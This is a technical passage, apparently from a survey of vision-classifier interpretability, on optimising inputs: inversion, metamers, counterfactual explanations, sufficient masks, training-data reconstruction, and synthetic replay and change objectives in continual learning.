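Optimised images can still be useful despite these results. In both kinds of experiment, viewers gave one answer and could not check it, whereas the researchers who studied the captioning network checked theirs by editing a photograph. If a check takes a few minutes, a method that suggests the right trigger less than half the time can be well worth using, but that success rate would be unacceptable if the image were the only evidence.

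Casper and colleagues say that finding trojans is neither a perfect nor a sufficient test of a method. Planted triggers tend to create unusually strong associations, so mistakes that a classifier learns on its own may be harder to find. According to the competition report, Prototype Generation's weak constraints may suit uncommon features, an advantage that the scores did not capture.

Choosing between two photographs is also a limited test because it covers one unit at a time, while a network may represent a feature by a combination of units. In that case, it would be better to picture the direction corresponding to that combination. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that their task closely mirrors how researchers use these images. That is true of the many papers that present one picture per unit and say what the unit detects.

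Real photographs did better than optimised images in most of these comparisons, so an analyst who has them should look at them first. After a network is updated, the analyst may no longer have those photographs, and the task becomes comparing two networks instead of describing one. Borowski and colleagues point out that their experiment doesn't show whether optimised images help people compare networks, and the later experiments with viewers didn't test this either.

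## Inversion, counterfactuals and other objectives for optimising an input

Gradient descent on an input, with the weights fixed, can optimise objectives other than the highest score. Each objective gives a different method, which can be used to answer a different question.

| Method | What the search looks for | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation | The input with the highest score | What excites this output most? |
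| Inversion | A natural-looking input that produces the same activations as a given photograph | What information does this layer retain? |
| Model metamers | Any input that produces the same activations | Which differences does the network ignore? |
| Counterfactual explanation | The nearest input that gets a different answer | What would have to change in this photograph? |
| Optimised mask or sufficient subset | The smallest part of a photograph that preserves the answer | Which part is enough? |
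| Training-data reconstruction | A set of inputs that accounts for the trained weights | Which examples did the network learn from? |

A toy classifier that separates wolves from dogs makes the differences concrete. Most wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, and most dogs stood on grass. Let a describe the animal's appearance, from −1 for a typical dog to 1 for a typical wolf, and let n be the amount of snow, from 0 to 1. The wolf score minus the dog score is

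s = a + 4n − 2

and the classifier answers "wolf" when s is positive. A husky in deep snow, with a = −0.5 and n = 1, gets 1.5 and the wrong label. A wolf on grass gets −1, which is also wrong.

Activation maximisation returns (1, 1), a typical wolf in deep snow. That might make an analyst suspicious of the snow, but a sound classifier with s = 4a + n − 2 would produce the same picture. Limiting the norm of (a, n) to 1 would give (0.24, 0.97) for the original classifier, which is nearly all snow. Neither picture explains the classifier's output for the husky.

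### Recovering a photograph from its activations

Inversion starts from a photograph x₀ and looks for an image x that produces the same activations Φ in a chosen layer:

minimise ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x)

R is a regulariser, as before. Mahendran and Vedaldi applied this to 100 photographs and all 20 layers of a network very similar to AlexNet. Inverting the convolutional layers produced a faithful but increasingly fuzzy photograph. Inverting the later layers produced similar parts in a different arrangement, such as several copies of a flamingo at different positions and sizes. Even an abstract pattern that belonged to none of the network's classes left recognisable traces in the last layer, so some information survives even though the classifier has no obvious use for it.

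In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to do the inversion. It recovered colours and rough contours even from the class probabilities, but like any learned prior, it may have added some details.

The regulariser has a similar effect. With a strong smoothness penalty, the last-layer activations of Mahendran and Vedaldi's images differed from the target by 8.5 per cent of the typical distance between the activations of two photographs. Weakening the penalty a hundredfold reduced the error to 5.3 per cent, but the images then barely resembled photographs.

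For the husky, inverting a layer that records both a and n would give back a husky in snow even if the later layers ignored n. The main weakness of inversion as an explanation is that it shows what information is available at a layer but not how the classifier uses it.

Inversion is now a routine part of other methods, including some that regenerate images of old classes for replay, but its quality still varies between networks. In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) needed about 30 minutes of computing per image. Their procedure worked well for two vision transformers and less well for a third, DINOv2. For CLIP they had to use a diffusion model instead. A reconstruction may therefore be poor because the search failed rather than because the layer lost the information.

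### Metamers: what the network ignores

Without the regulariser, inversion tests what a network ignores. A linear layer that computed 4,096 activations from 154,587 pixel values would leave at least 150,491 independent directions in which the image could change without affecting any activation. Vision scientists call physically different stimuli "metamers" if they look the same to people. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to networks.

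They started from white noise and adjusted it until its activations at one stage matched those of a photograph. In a network where information flows only forward, every later stage then matches too, including the output. They kept an image only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than those of random pairs of photographs match each other, and the network gave it the same label as the photograph. People then sorted the images into 16 categories. For all ten standard networks, people recognised fewer images as the matched stage got later, and their accuracy was close to chance at the latest stages. Networks trained without labels and networks for recognising speech gave similar results.

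Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but training with random noise of the same size did not. A smoothness penalty in the search also helped, but less. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

The experiment shows that these networks treat far more images as equivalent than people do, but it does not show that they ignore shape. The images that produce the target activations include the original photograph, which is recognisable, as well as many unrecognisable images, and a search from noise ends at one of the latter.

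Much of this excess differs from network to network. Feather and colleagues found that other networks also did poorly on the metamers that people couldn't recognise. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) therefore optimised one image to match the original's activations in several networks at once. If one network computes x₁ + x₂ and another x₁ − x₂, many images match the original in either network, but only the original matches in both. The study used networks rather than people to score how recognisable the metamers were. Late-stage metamers became recognisable with four convolutional networks but not with four vision transformers. Adversarially trained transformers gave natural-looking images that still scored poorly.

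*Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (Ono, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 80 networks in 15 design families, each fitted to predict brain responses to photographs. On a scale where 1 is the average difference between two unrelated images, a metamer's predicted responses were off by 0.087 within the family that produced it and 0.413 in other families. Some gap was to be expected because the search had used all the networks in the first family. The more informative result is that the pattern of transfer between families was almost the same for different sets of photographs. The same test could compare a classifier with its updated version.

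Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, argue that showing people a network's metamers studies human vision only indirectly. They instead changed photographs along directions taken from a network, adjusting the size of the change according to whether viewers could see it. Viewers were less sensitive to changes in early-layer features than in late-layer ones, which Kamao and colleagues interpret as poorer agreement between people and the network at the early stages. Feather and colleagues found the largest disagreement at the late stages, but they asked people what an image showed, not whether it looked different.

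An image of snow with no animal (a = 0, n = 0.875) has the same score as the husky, 1.5. This metamer would expose the problem. But the search could instead return a typical wolf in thinner snow (a = 1, n = 0.625), which also scores 1.5, and in a real network it would probably return something like static.

### Counterfactuals: the nearest different answer

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for a decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. To find such a statement, they solve

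min over x′, max over λ of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, y′ is the desired output and d measures distance. Raising λ forces the output towards y′, while d keeps x′ close to x.

The counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of distance d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With unscaled squared distance, reaching an average prediction required an impossible grade average of 8.4. When they instead divided each change by how much that feature typically varies and summed the absolute values, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9. The second distance favours changing few features, which makes the result easier to state.

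For the husky, the nearest change is to reduce the snow from 1 to just under 0.625. Changing only the animal can't work, because even a typical dog in deep snow scores 1. This answer is much more direct than the one activation maximisation gives, and it concerns the misclassified photograph itself.

For other photographs, a counterfactual can still fail to reveal the snow's influence. A typical wolf with n = 0.5 scores 1, and either removing a quarter of a unit of snow or making the animal ambiguous, with a = 0, changes the answer. If snow typically varies by 0.05 across the photographs and appearance by 0.5, the weighted distances are 5 for the snow and 2 for the animal, so the counterfactual changes the animal and leaves the snow alone. Wachter and colleagues warn that a feature that stays the same in a counterfactual may still have influenced the decision.

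For images, the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer is usually an adversarial example, which Wachter and colleagues call "a counterfactual by a different name". They wanted a better description of natural images before anyone relied on counterfactuals for them. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, avoid such invisible changes by searching a compact representation of images instead of searching pixel by pixel.

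Most recent methods use a diffusion model for this purpose. According to *FiRe* (2026), DiME introduced the approach. It adds noise to the photograph, then removes the noise while the classifier's gradient pushes the image towards the new class. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the conflict between the generator, which pulls towards realistic images, and the classifier, which pulls towards the target class. It splits the classifier's push into a part along the generator's direction and a part at right angles to it, and shrinks the part along the generator's direction only when it opposes that direction. If the generator's direction is (1, 0) and the classifier's push is (−0.2, 0.98), the adjusted push is (−0.12, 0.98). For stronger conflicts, *CLEAR* removes the opposing part entirely.

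On a task that added or removed smiles in portraits, CLEAR changed the classifier's answer in 99.6 per cent of cases and ran 2.5 times as fast as the strongest competitor. Its images were closer to real portraits than those of any other method tested. But these measures reward realism and small edits. CLEAR edits only the region that a heat map marks as relevant to the new class. If the map for "dog" marked only the husky, CLEAR would leave the snow unchanged.

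Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that a counterfactual that exposes a classifier's reliance on the background is worth more than one that only looks good. They also point out that a realistic image can still be adversarial, because a classifier's score can fluctuate between very similar photographs. To address this, they propose searching on a smoother copy of the classifier and making each new counterfactual change something different. The copy might differ from the original in ways that matter, so the final image needs to be checked on the original. *Looking in the mirror* raises a related concern about methods that use an outside encoder. The 2025 paper says such an encoder may introduce its own bias.

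*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, by Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), reports a real counterpart to the snow in a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. A sparse autoencoder supplied 6,144 candidate features, and a diffusion model redrew each photograph with one feature changed. The researchers ranked the features by how often the edited picture changed the classifier's answer. One of the top features was a view down a receding railway track, with 40 confirmed changes. Retraining the classifier to ignore it raised the average accuracy across photographs with and without such tracks from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent. The small gain suggests that the shortcut was real but caused few errors.

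### The smallest part that preserves the answer

A counterfactual shows what would change an answer. Optimised masks show what is enough to keep it. Ruth Fong, Mandela Patrick and Andrea Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the area of a mask m and look for the position and shape that keep the score highest:

m* = argmax over masks of area A of s(m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ b)

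The mask is 1 where the photograph x remains visible and 0 where a replacement b, such as a blurred copy, covers it. Repeating the search with different amounts of visible area gives the smallest area that preserves a chosen score.

Brandon Carter and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, look for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels or words that keeps the score above a threshold when everything else is hidden. Their procedure hides features one at a time, least important first, until all are hidden, then restores them in reverse order until the score passes the threshold. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), Carter and colleagues found that classifiers of small photographs remained confident with 95 per cent of the image hidden, although people could make out nothing meaningful in the remainder. Those remaining pixels carried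 real statistical information about the classes, so such subsets are not necessarily errors of the search.

In the husky example, suppose hidden areas add nothing to a or n. A fully hidden image scores −2, and the husky alone scores −2.5. Just over half of the snow is enough to produce the label "wolf", so the smallest sufficient part contains no animal. No other method in the table gives such clear evidence from a single photograph.

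But the result depends on what replaces the hidden parts of the image. A blurred copy of deep snow is still white. If the classifier treats it as snow, a fully blurred image has a = 0 and n = 1, scores 2 and gets the label "wolf", so the search would return an empty mask. An image can also have more than one sufficient part. For a typical wolf in deep snow, just over half of the snow is enough, and so is the wolf with just over a quarter of the snow.

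### Reconstructing the training examples

Training-data reconstruction asks which examples could have produced the weights. It relies on a theoretical result about networks with two classes. The margin is the smallest amount by which any training example falls on the correct side of the decision boundary. If multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant, long training by very small gradient steps leads towards weights θ that satisfy the conditions for a maximum margin. Up to overall scale, these weights obey

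θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇_θ φ(xᵢ; θ)

where φ is the network's output, yᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on the class, and λᵢ is never negative. Only examples at the margin have a λᵢ above zero. In a linear classifier, the gradient with respect to the weights is the example itself, so the weights are a weighted sum of training examples.

An attacker who has the weights can treat the examples as unknown and minimise the difference between the two sides of the equation. There must be enough equations to determine the examples, since infinitely many pairs of examples could add up to the two weights (1, 4). Oz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units on 100 images, each represented by 768 numbers from a large pretrained model. With one multiplier per image, there are 100 × 769 = 76,900 unknowns and about 384,000 weights to match. The method struggles with linear classifiers, which would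 have only about 768 weights in this setting.

They searched for 500 candidates at a time, repeated this up to 100 times, and turned the best candidates into pictures by inversion. Many of the pictures closely resembled training photographs of food, animals and plants. At first they used the real training set to pick the best candidates. They then showed that an attacker without access to the training data could group similar candidates and invert one from each large group.

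Oz and colleagues also tried activation maximisation for the same purpose, once on the 768 numbers and once on the image itself. Both versions produced pictures with some relation to the training classes, but the reconstructions were worse than those from the margin condition. They judged this by eye and give no scores. The result is still plausible, because activation maximisation seeks the highest possible score, whereas the margin condition depends on the training examples with the lowest correct scores. So if activation maximisation produces a picture that looks like pizza, the resemblance doesn't show that the picture is a copy of a training photograph.

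The method works much less well without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, or when there are more training images per weight. The researchers trained only the small classifier and left the pretrained model unchanged, so their result doesn't show that the attack would work on a large network trained end to end.

If the wolf-or-dog classifier's training photographs had been deleted, a successful reconstruction could still reveal that nearly all the wolves stood in snow. But reconstruction tends to recover examples near the decision boundary, such as a wolf in thin snow or a dog in a snowy garden, where the link between wolves and snow is weakest.

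## Regenerating old classes in continual learning

When a classifier has to learn new classes and the photographs of the old ones are no longer available, optimised inputs can replace those photographs. Before the update, a researcher saves a copy of the classifier and uses it to synthesise inputs for each old class. The classifier then trains on these inputs and the new photographs together.

This form of replay also tests the optimisation method without relying on viewers' opinions of the images. If a synthesised image captures what the classifier has learned about a class, training on it should help the classifier keep recognising that class, and accuracy on real photographs of the class measures whether it does.

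### The DeepInversion objective

Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, introduced DeepInversion, the starting point for most later work. For a target class y, it minimises

−log P_y(x) + α₁TV(x) + α₂‖x‖ + α₃F(x)

The first term is the classification loss, which is small when the saved classifier gives class y a probability close to 1. The next two are the usual image penalties, total variation for smoothness and the norm for extreme pixel values. The last term compares activations inside the network with stored statistics:

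F(x) = Σₗ [ ‖μₗ(x) − mₗ‖ + ‖σ²ₗ(x) − vₗ‖ ]

These statistics come from batch normalisation layers, which appear in most convolutional networks and rescale each channel's activations during training. Each layer keeps a running average of the channel means, mₗ, and variances, vₗ, over the training photographs. Yin and colleagues optimise many images at once and compute the channel means, μₗ, and variances, σ²ₗ, of the synthetic batch. If a fur channel averaged 2 on the photographs but averages 7 on the batch, the penalty pushes the search towards less fur. VITAL needs 50 photographs of a class for a similar comparison, whereas this method uses statistics already stored in the network.

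The adaptive version adds a term for use while a second network is learning from the first. The saved network is the teacher and the learning network is the student. With P_T and P_S for their class probabilities, the extra term is

α₄[1 − JS(P_T(x), P_S(x))]

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows the more they differ. Minimising the term therefore favours images on which the student disagrees with the teacher.

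A linear example shows why this helps. Suppose the teacher scores an image (a, b) as 2a + b, and the student has trained only on the teacher's best image of norm 1, (0.894, 0.447), which scores 2.236. A student that computes 2.5a gives this image the same score, although it ignores b. The two scores differ most at (−0.447, 0.894), where the teacher gives 0 and the student −1.12. A linear student that matches the teacher on both images must have weights 2 and 1.

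In practice, the classification loss keeps the new images within the target class. For the class "hand-held computer", the extra term made hands appear in the images. The teacher associated hands with the class, but the earlier images had not shown them.

Yin and colleagues tested the terms by training students from scratch on synthetic images alone. The students learned to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, a procedure called distillation. The researchers then tested them on real photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Each row below adds a term to the one above it.

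| Objective for the images | Student accuracy, VGG-11 teacher (%) | Student accuracy, ResNet-34 teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 13.55 | 13.61 |
| With image penalties | 36.59 | 29.98 |
| With stored statistics | 84.16 | 91.43 |
| With teacher–student disagreement | 90.78 | 93.26 |
| The teacher itself | 92.34 | 95.42 |

Students trained on images optimised with the classification loss alone did little better than guessing, even though the teachers classified those images with high confidence. Using the stored statistics improved the students' results by far the most.

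### Adding birds and flowers to ImageNet

Yin and colleagues extended a ResNet-18 trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes to also recognise 200 species of bird or 102 kinds of flower. They synthesised 250 images for each old class, then trained the network to give these images the same class probabilities as before while learning the labels of the new photographs.

| What represents the old classes | ImageNet accuracy after adding birds (%) | ImageNet accuracy after adding flowers (%) |
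|---|---|---|
| Nothing (LwF.MC) | 53.98 | 55.62 |
| Images made with image penalties only | 56.02 | 65.69 |
| DeepInversion images | 65.54 | 68.03 |
| Real ImageNet photographs | 68.09 | 68.73 |

LwF.MC replays no images and instead trains the network to preserve its old-class outputs on the new photographs. DeepInversion images worked nearly as well as real photographs in both cases. Images made without stored statistics also did well when the new classes were flowers, even though students trained on similar images alone had reached less than 40 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network already trained on the old classes needs much less information from the images than one learning them from scratch.

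However, DeepInversion did no better than LwF.MC, and sometimes slightly worse, on the standard tests of continual learning, which divide one dataset into groups of classes. Yin and colleagues suspected that synthetic images work better when the old and new classes look different.

### Separating synthetic from real

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Always Be Dreaming*, found a more specific cause. During the update, all images of old classes are synthetic and all images of new classes are real, so the network can tell them apart by detecting signs of synthesis, without using what the images show. At test time, the photographs of old classes are real too, so the network assigns them to new classes.

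To check this, Smith and colleagues trained a network on ten classes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and then on ten more. They measured how far apart two sets of images, A and B, were in the layer before the class scores:

distance(A, B) = ‖(μ_A − μ_B)/σ_A‖

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each unit's activation. With DeepInversion's training procedure, real photographs of the first ten classes were much further from synthetic images of those classes than from real photographs of the next ten.

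A two-feature example shows how such a gap causes errors. The first feature is −1 for an old class and 1 for a new one, and the second is −3 for a synthetic image and 3 for a real one. The old class's training images are synthetic, so they are at (−1, −3), while the new class's are real, so they are at (1, 3). A real photograph of the old class is at (−1, 3), which is 6 away from the old class's training images but only 2 away from the new class's, so a classifier that picks the nearer group assigns it to the new class.

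Smith and colleagues changed the training in three ways:

- The network learned its features for the new classes by comparing these classes only with one another. Detecting synthetic images doesn't help with that comparison.
- A penalty, ‖W f_new(x) − W f_old(x)‖², limited changes in the activations f before the class scores. W holds the saved weights that turn these activations into old-class scores, so a change counts only as far as it would alter those scores.
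- A loss over all classes, old and new, adjusted only the last layer. It could not teach the earlier layers to detect synthetic images.

They also trained a small image generator on the saved classifier, using losses much like DeepInversion's, and discarded the generator after each update. The table gives the accuracy over all 100 classes after the last update.

| Method | 5 groups (%) | 10 groups (%) | 20 groups (%) |
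|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 16.4 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| LwF.MC, no replay | 32.5 | 17.1 | 7.7 |
| DeepInversion's training procedure | 18.8 | 10.9 | 5.7 |
| *Always Be Dreaming* | 43.9 | 33.7 | 20.0 |
| Simple replay of 2,000 real photographs | 34.0 | 24.0 | 14.9 |
| All classes learned together | 69.9 | 69.9 | 69.9 |

The third and fourth rows used the same method of making images. With ten groups, changing only how the network learned from the images tripled the final accuracy. The images also contributed, because accuracy fell from 33.7 to 12.7 per cent when Smith and colleagues left them out of the penalty on changed activations. So a poor result at replay doesn't prove that the images lack information about the old classes.

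The method had less success with larger photographs. In a single run on 50 ImageNet classes, it reached 71.5 per cent, while LwF.MC reached 72.7 per cent without replaying anything.

*Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* (2026) describes the same failure even with high-quality images from a modern text-to-image model. The researchers used a vision-language model to write detailed captions for the old photographs, kept the captions, and later generated pictures from them. After training on these pictures, the network could still distinguish the classes within each old group, but it assigned most real photographs of old classes to the newest group.

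Their remedy, DREAM, also generates synthetic images of the new classes, for which real photographs are available. Comparing the two shows how synthetic and real images differ when the class is the same. In the two-feature example, the new class averages (1, 3) for real images and (1, −3) for synthetic ones. DREAM subtracts the real average from all real images and the synthetic average from all synthetic ones. This moves both the synthetic old images, at (−1, −3), and the real old photographs, at (−1, 3), to (−2, 0). DREAM then weakens any remaining directions in which the two kinds of image differ, since removing them completely could also discard information about the classes. On four image collections, DREAM outperformed other methods that store no old photographs.

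### Matching the features of each class

Besides the training procedure, the synthetic images themselves can cause problems if they differ from photographs. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning*, plotted the activations of both kinds of image in two dimensions. The synthetic images formed visibly different clusters from the photographs, even for classes that the network had only just learned, so forgetting can't explain the gap. Tong and colleagues point out that many different activations give the correct class a high probability, so minimising the classification loss can produce unrealistic ones.

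The stored statistics don't prevent this, because they combine all the classes. Suppose a fur channel has an activation of 4 for dogs and 0 for cars. A batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. A batch with equal numbers of furry cars and bald dogs has the same mean and variance.

Tong and colleagues therefore save the mean and variance of the final activations for each class separately. To make a replay image, they draw a list of activations from that class's Gaussian distribution and search for an input that produces it. A small extra network helps them choose lists that differ from one another, so the images cover more of the class.

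They also shorten the search by going backwards through the network. They first find an input to the last layer that gives the chosen activations, then an input to the layer before it that gives this result, and so on down to the image. For each layer l, the search minimises

‖gₗ(oₗ₋₁) − oₗ‖² + KL(synthetic statistics ‖ stored statistics)

where gₗ is the layer, oₗ is the output it has to produce and oₗ₋₁ is the input being sought. The KL divergence compares two Gaussian distributions with the given means and variances. One layer is much easier to invert than a whole network, and a short search through the full network then corrects the accumulated errors. With CLIP, this cut the time per input from 23 seconds to 7.

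With a small ResNet and ten groups of classes, the final accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 43.90 per cent, compared with 41.80 per cent for R-DFCIL, an earlier inversion method. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it was 32.43 per cent, compared with 29.05 per cent for R-DFCIL. With 20 groups, the gains were only about one point.

On CIFAR-100, a method that trains small modules added to CLIP reached 79.40 per cent accuracy without replay. Replaying inputs optimised for the classification loss lowered this to 77.84 per cent, while replaying inputs with realistic activations raised it to 81.06 per cent. Replaying inputs that the saved model assigns to the right class can therefore make the model worse at recognising that class. On 200 species of bird, replay raised accuracy from 61.07 to 67.26 per cent, but the best method that stored real photographs reached 81.64 per cent.

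*Stop Marginalizing My Dreams* (Krukowski, Tabor and colleagues, 2026) identifies another gap, which is that matching the mean and variance of each channel ignores which channels are active together. If an eye channel and an ear channel are both 1 in half of the photographs and both 0 in the rest, each has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Synthetic images that each have either an eye or an ear, but never both, can have the same means and variances.

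Storing the relation between every pair of N channels would take about N²/2 numbers. Krukowski and colleagues instead give each channel a position aᵢ on a line and assume that nearby channels vary together, with a strength of exp(−|aᵢ − aⱼ|). Two more numbers per channel, for scale and independent variation, bring the total to 3N. Their method raised the accuracy averaged over all stages by up to 1.48 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.44 on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with the method of Tong and colleagues. These small gains suggest that missing correlations account for little of the remaining forgetting, or that positions on a line capture them poorly.

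### Recovering borderline examples from the weights

*Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel, 2024) describes ReCL, which reconstructs old training data from the network's saved weights, whereas the methods above start from a class the network should recognise or activations it should produce. ReCL uses the same margin condition as other attempts to reconstruct training data. It takes noise images, divides the old labels evenly among them, and adjusts the images until together they account for the saved weights as well as possible. A further penalty keeps the pixels within their normal range.

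Examples close to a decision boundary may suit replay better than extreme ones. Suppose two old classes differ in one feature and the boundary is at 0. If the replayed examples are at −10 and 10, the updated network can put the boundary almost anywhere between them, whereas examples at −0.1 and 0.1 keep the boundary close to 0.

On handwritten digits split into five pairs, with 100 training images per digit, ReCL raised final accuracy from 50.34 to 73.18 per cent. The starting figure is far above the 19.89 per cent that van de Ven and colleagues measured without protection, so this network forgot much less even without ReCL. On CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy rose only from 15.87 to 20.15 per cent. ReCL also helped when Janetzky and colleagues combined it with existing methods for reducing forgetting, but they did not compare it with DeepInversion. Their results show that reconstructed examples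 can be useful, but do not show that borderline examples are better than images with a high class score.

### Useful inputs and recognisable images

An image can be useful for training even if it isn't recognisable. DAFL, another method that trains a generator on a fixed teacher, made images that Yin and colleagues call "unrecognizable" and compare to fooling images. Yet a student trained on them reached 92.22 per cent on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the 91.43 per cent from the much more realistic images made by ordinary DeepInversion. Tong and colleagues got better results with CLIP when they replayed inputs to a later stage of the model instead of pixels. *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) goes further and samples internal states directly, without generating an image.

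One reason is that distillation transfers information through the teacher's outputs as well as the images. In the linear example, the second image scored 0 and did not resemble the class at all, but the teacher's output for it corrected the student's weights, which ten copies of the best image would not have done. Varied inputs with accurate outputs can preserve a class even if none of the inputs is a good picture of it.

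Resemblance to the old photographs isn't a reliable guide to a reconstruction's usefulness. When Janetzky and colleagues chose ReCL's settings by how closely the reconstructions resembled stored photographs, it worked better than with the default settings, but it worked best when they chose settings by how well the reconstructions accounted for the network's weights. Tong and colleagues found that removing the smoothness penalty from their search made no difference to replay results with ResNets, although such penalties are among the main tools for making optimised images readable.

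Replay is therefore a poor test of whether an image explains a class to a person, but a better one of whether a set of inputs, with the teacher's answers, contains enough information to reproduce the classifier's behaviour. The CIFAR-10 students provide the clearest evidence, because within each column the teacher and student designs stayed the same while the objective for the images changed. The inputs with the highest probability for their class were almost useless until the search also matched how the network responds to ordinary photographs.

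## Finding the inputs whose predictions change most after an update

An analyst who saved a copy of a classifier before an update can make an optimised image from each version and compare the two. Alternatively, the analyst can run one search for the input on which the versions differ most:

x* = argmaxₓ D(P_new(x), P_old(x))

P_old(x) and P_new(x) are the class probabilities before and after the update, and D is a measure of how far apart they are, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is a change objective. Both networks stay fixed during the search.

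### Comparing two pictures or searching for the difference

Suppose each image is a point (a, b) on the unit circle, and an update changes a class score from 2a + b to 2a. The image with the highest score is (0.894, 0.447) before the update and (1, 0) after it. Their cosine similarity is 0.894, so they look alike, and a viewer might attribute the small difference to the search. The old score minus the new one is b, and maximising this difference gives the image (0, 1). This image contains only the evidence that the classifier no longer uses, and its score falls from 1 to 0.

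Comparing pictures can also fail completely. The functions 0.9a + 0.1b and 0.1a + 0.9b had the same best image when each pixel was limited to between 0 and 1, but a search for the input where they differ most finds (1, 0). The functions max(1.01a, b) and max(a, 1.01b) had completely different best images, but the same search finds a difference of at most 0.01, so the analyst can see that such an update hardly mattered.

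Comparing probabilities instead of scores ignores any amount that an update adds equally to every class score, but it gives a slightly different image. In the first example, suppose there is one other class, whose score is always 0. The probability of the first class then falls furthest at about (−0.16, 0.99), from 66 to 42 per cent, whereas at (0, 1) it falls from 73 to 50 per cent. The negative value of a lowers the class's score, so losing b is enough to change the predicted class. Searches for a change in probability tend to favour such borderline inputs, because a small change in the scores affects the probabilities most there.

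A change objective shows only what the update changed. In this example, it does not show that the classifier still uses a, which an ordinary optimised image would show.

### Stored examples that an update would damage

In continual learning, researchers use change objectives to decide which old examples to replay. Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019), in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, consider a model that sees each new example only once, in small batches, and has too little time to replay its whole memory at every step. Many old examples don't need replaying because training on the new batch leaves their loss unchanged or lowers it, so Maximally Interfered Retrieval finds the examples whose loss would increase most.

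The method first makes a trial update on the new batch, with α for the size of the training step:

θ_trial = θ − α∇L(new batch; θ)

It then draws a random subset of the stored examples, 50 in most of the tests, and gives each one a score:

ℓ(x, y; θ_trial) − ℓ(x, y; θ)

Here ℓ is the loss on image x with label y. For instance, a stored image of a 4 whose loss would rise from 0.2 to 1.5 scores 1.3. A badly written 7 whose loss would rise from 2.0 to 2.1 scores only 0.1, although its loss is higher than the 4's both before and after. The real update uses the new batch together with the examples that scored highest.

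On CIFAR-10 photographs split into five pairs of classes, with 100 stored photographs per class, this raised final accuracy from 41.3 per cent with random replay to 47.6 per cent. With 20 per class, accuracy rose from 27.5 to 29.8 per cent. The chosen examples are real photographs, so people can look at them to see what the update could damage. But the method can't find damage to anything the memory doesn't contain.

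Aljundi and colleagues also tried searching the code of an image generator. There are no true labels for generated images, so this version compares the predictions before and after the trial update:

maximise KL(P_old ‖ P_trial) − αH(P_old)

Here α weights a penalty on the entropy H, which is high when the old model spreads its probability over several classes. The search starts from the codes of the new images, on the assumption that the old examples whose predictions are most likely to change share features with the new ones. For example, a new 9 might resemble an old 4 or 7.

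The method needed the entropy penalty to do better than replaying random generated images. In one set of runs on handwritten digits, accuracy was 83.0 per cent with the full method, 80.0 with random images and 78.3 without the penalty. The generator sometimes drew blurred mixtures of digits. Predictions on these can change a great deal without any loss of useful knowledge, so a large change is informative only if the old prediction was worth keeping.

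### One anchor for each class

Chaudhry, Gordo and colleagues (2020), in *Using Hindsight to Anchor Past Knowledge in Continual Learning*, build vulnerable inputs instead of choosing them from memory. Their method, Hindsight Anchor Learning, makes one image, called an anchor, for each class in each task. The ideal anchor e for class y is the input whose loss will rise most by the end of training:

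maximise ℓ(e, y; θ_end) − ℓ(e, y; θ_now)

The final weights, θ_end, don't exist yet, so the method simulates forgetting. It trains a temporary copy of the model for one pass over a small memory of past examples and uses its weights in place of θ_end. The search for the anchor starts from random noise and follows the gradient of this objective. A penalty keeps the anchor's internal features close to the average for the task.

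At each later training step, the method tries out an ordinary update and measures how much the predictions at the anchors would change. It then makes the real update with a penalty on that change.

Chaudhry and colleagues tested this on groups of five classes from CIFAR-100, with one real photograph per class in memory, and told the model which group each test image came from. Accuracy was 56.2 per cent with replay alone and 60.4 per cent with replay and anchors. An anchor takes up as much memory as a photograph, so they also tried replacing the anchors with a second photograph per class, which gave 58.6 per cent. When they computed the anchors using the real future tasks, accuracy rose only to 61.1 per cent, so simulated forgetting was a good substitute for those tasks on this test.

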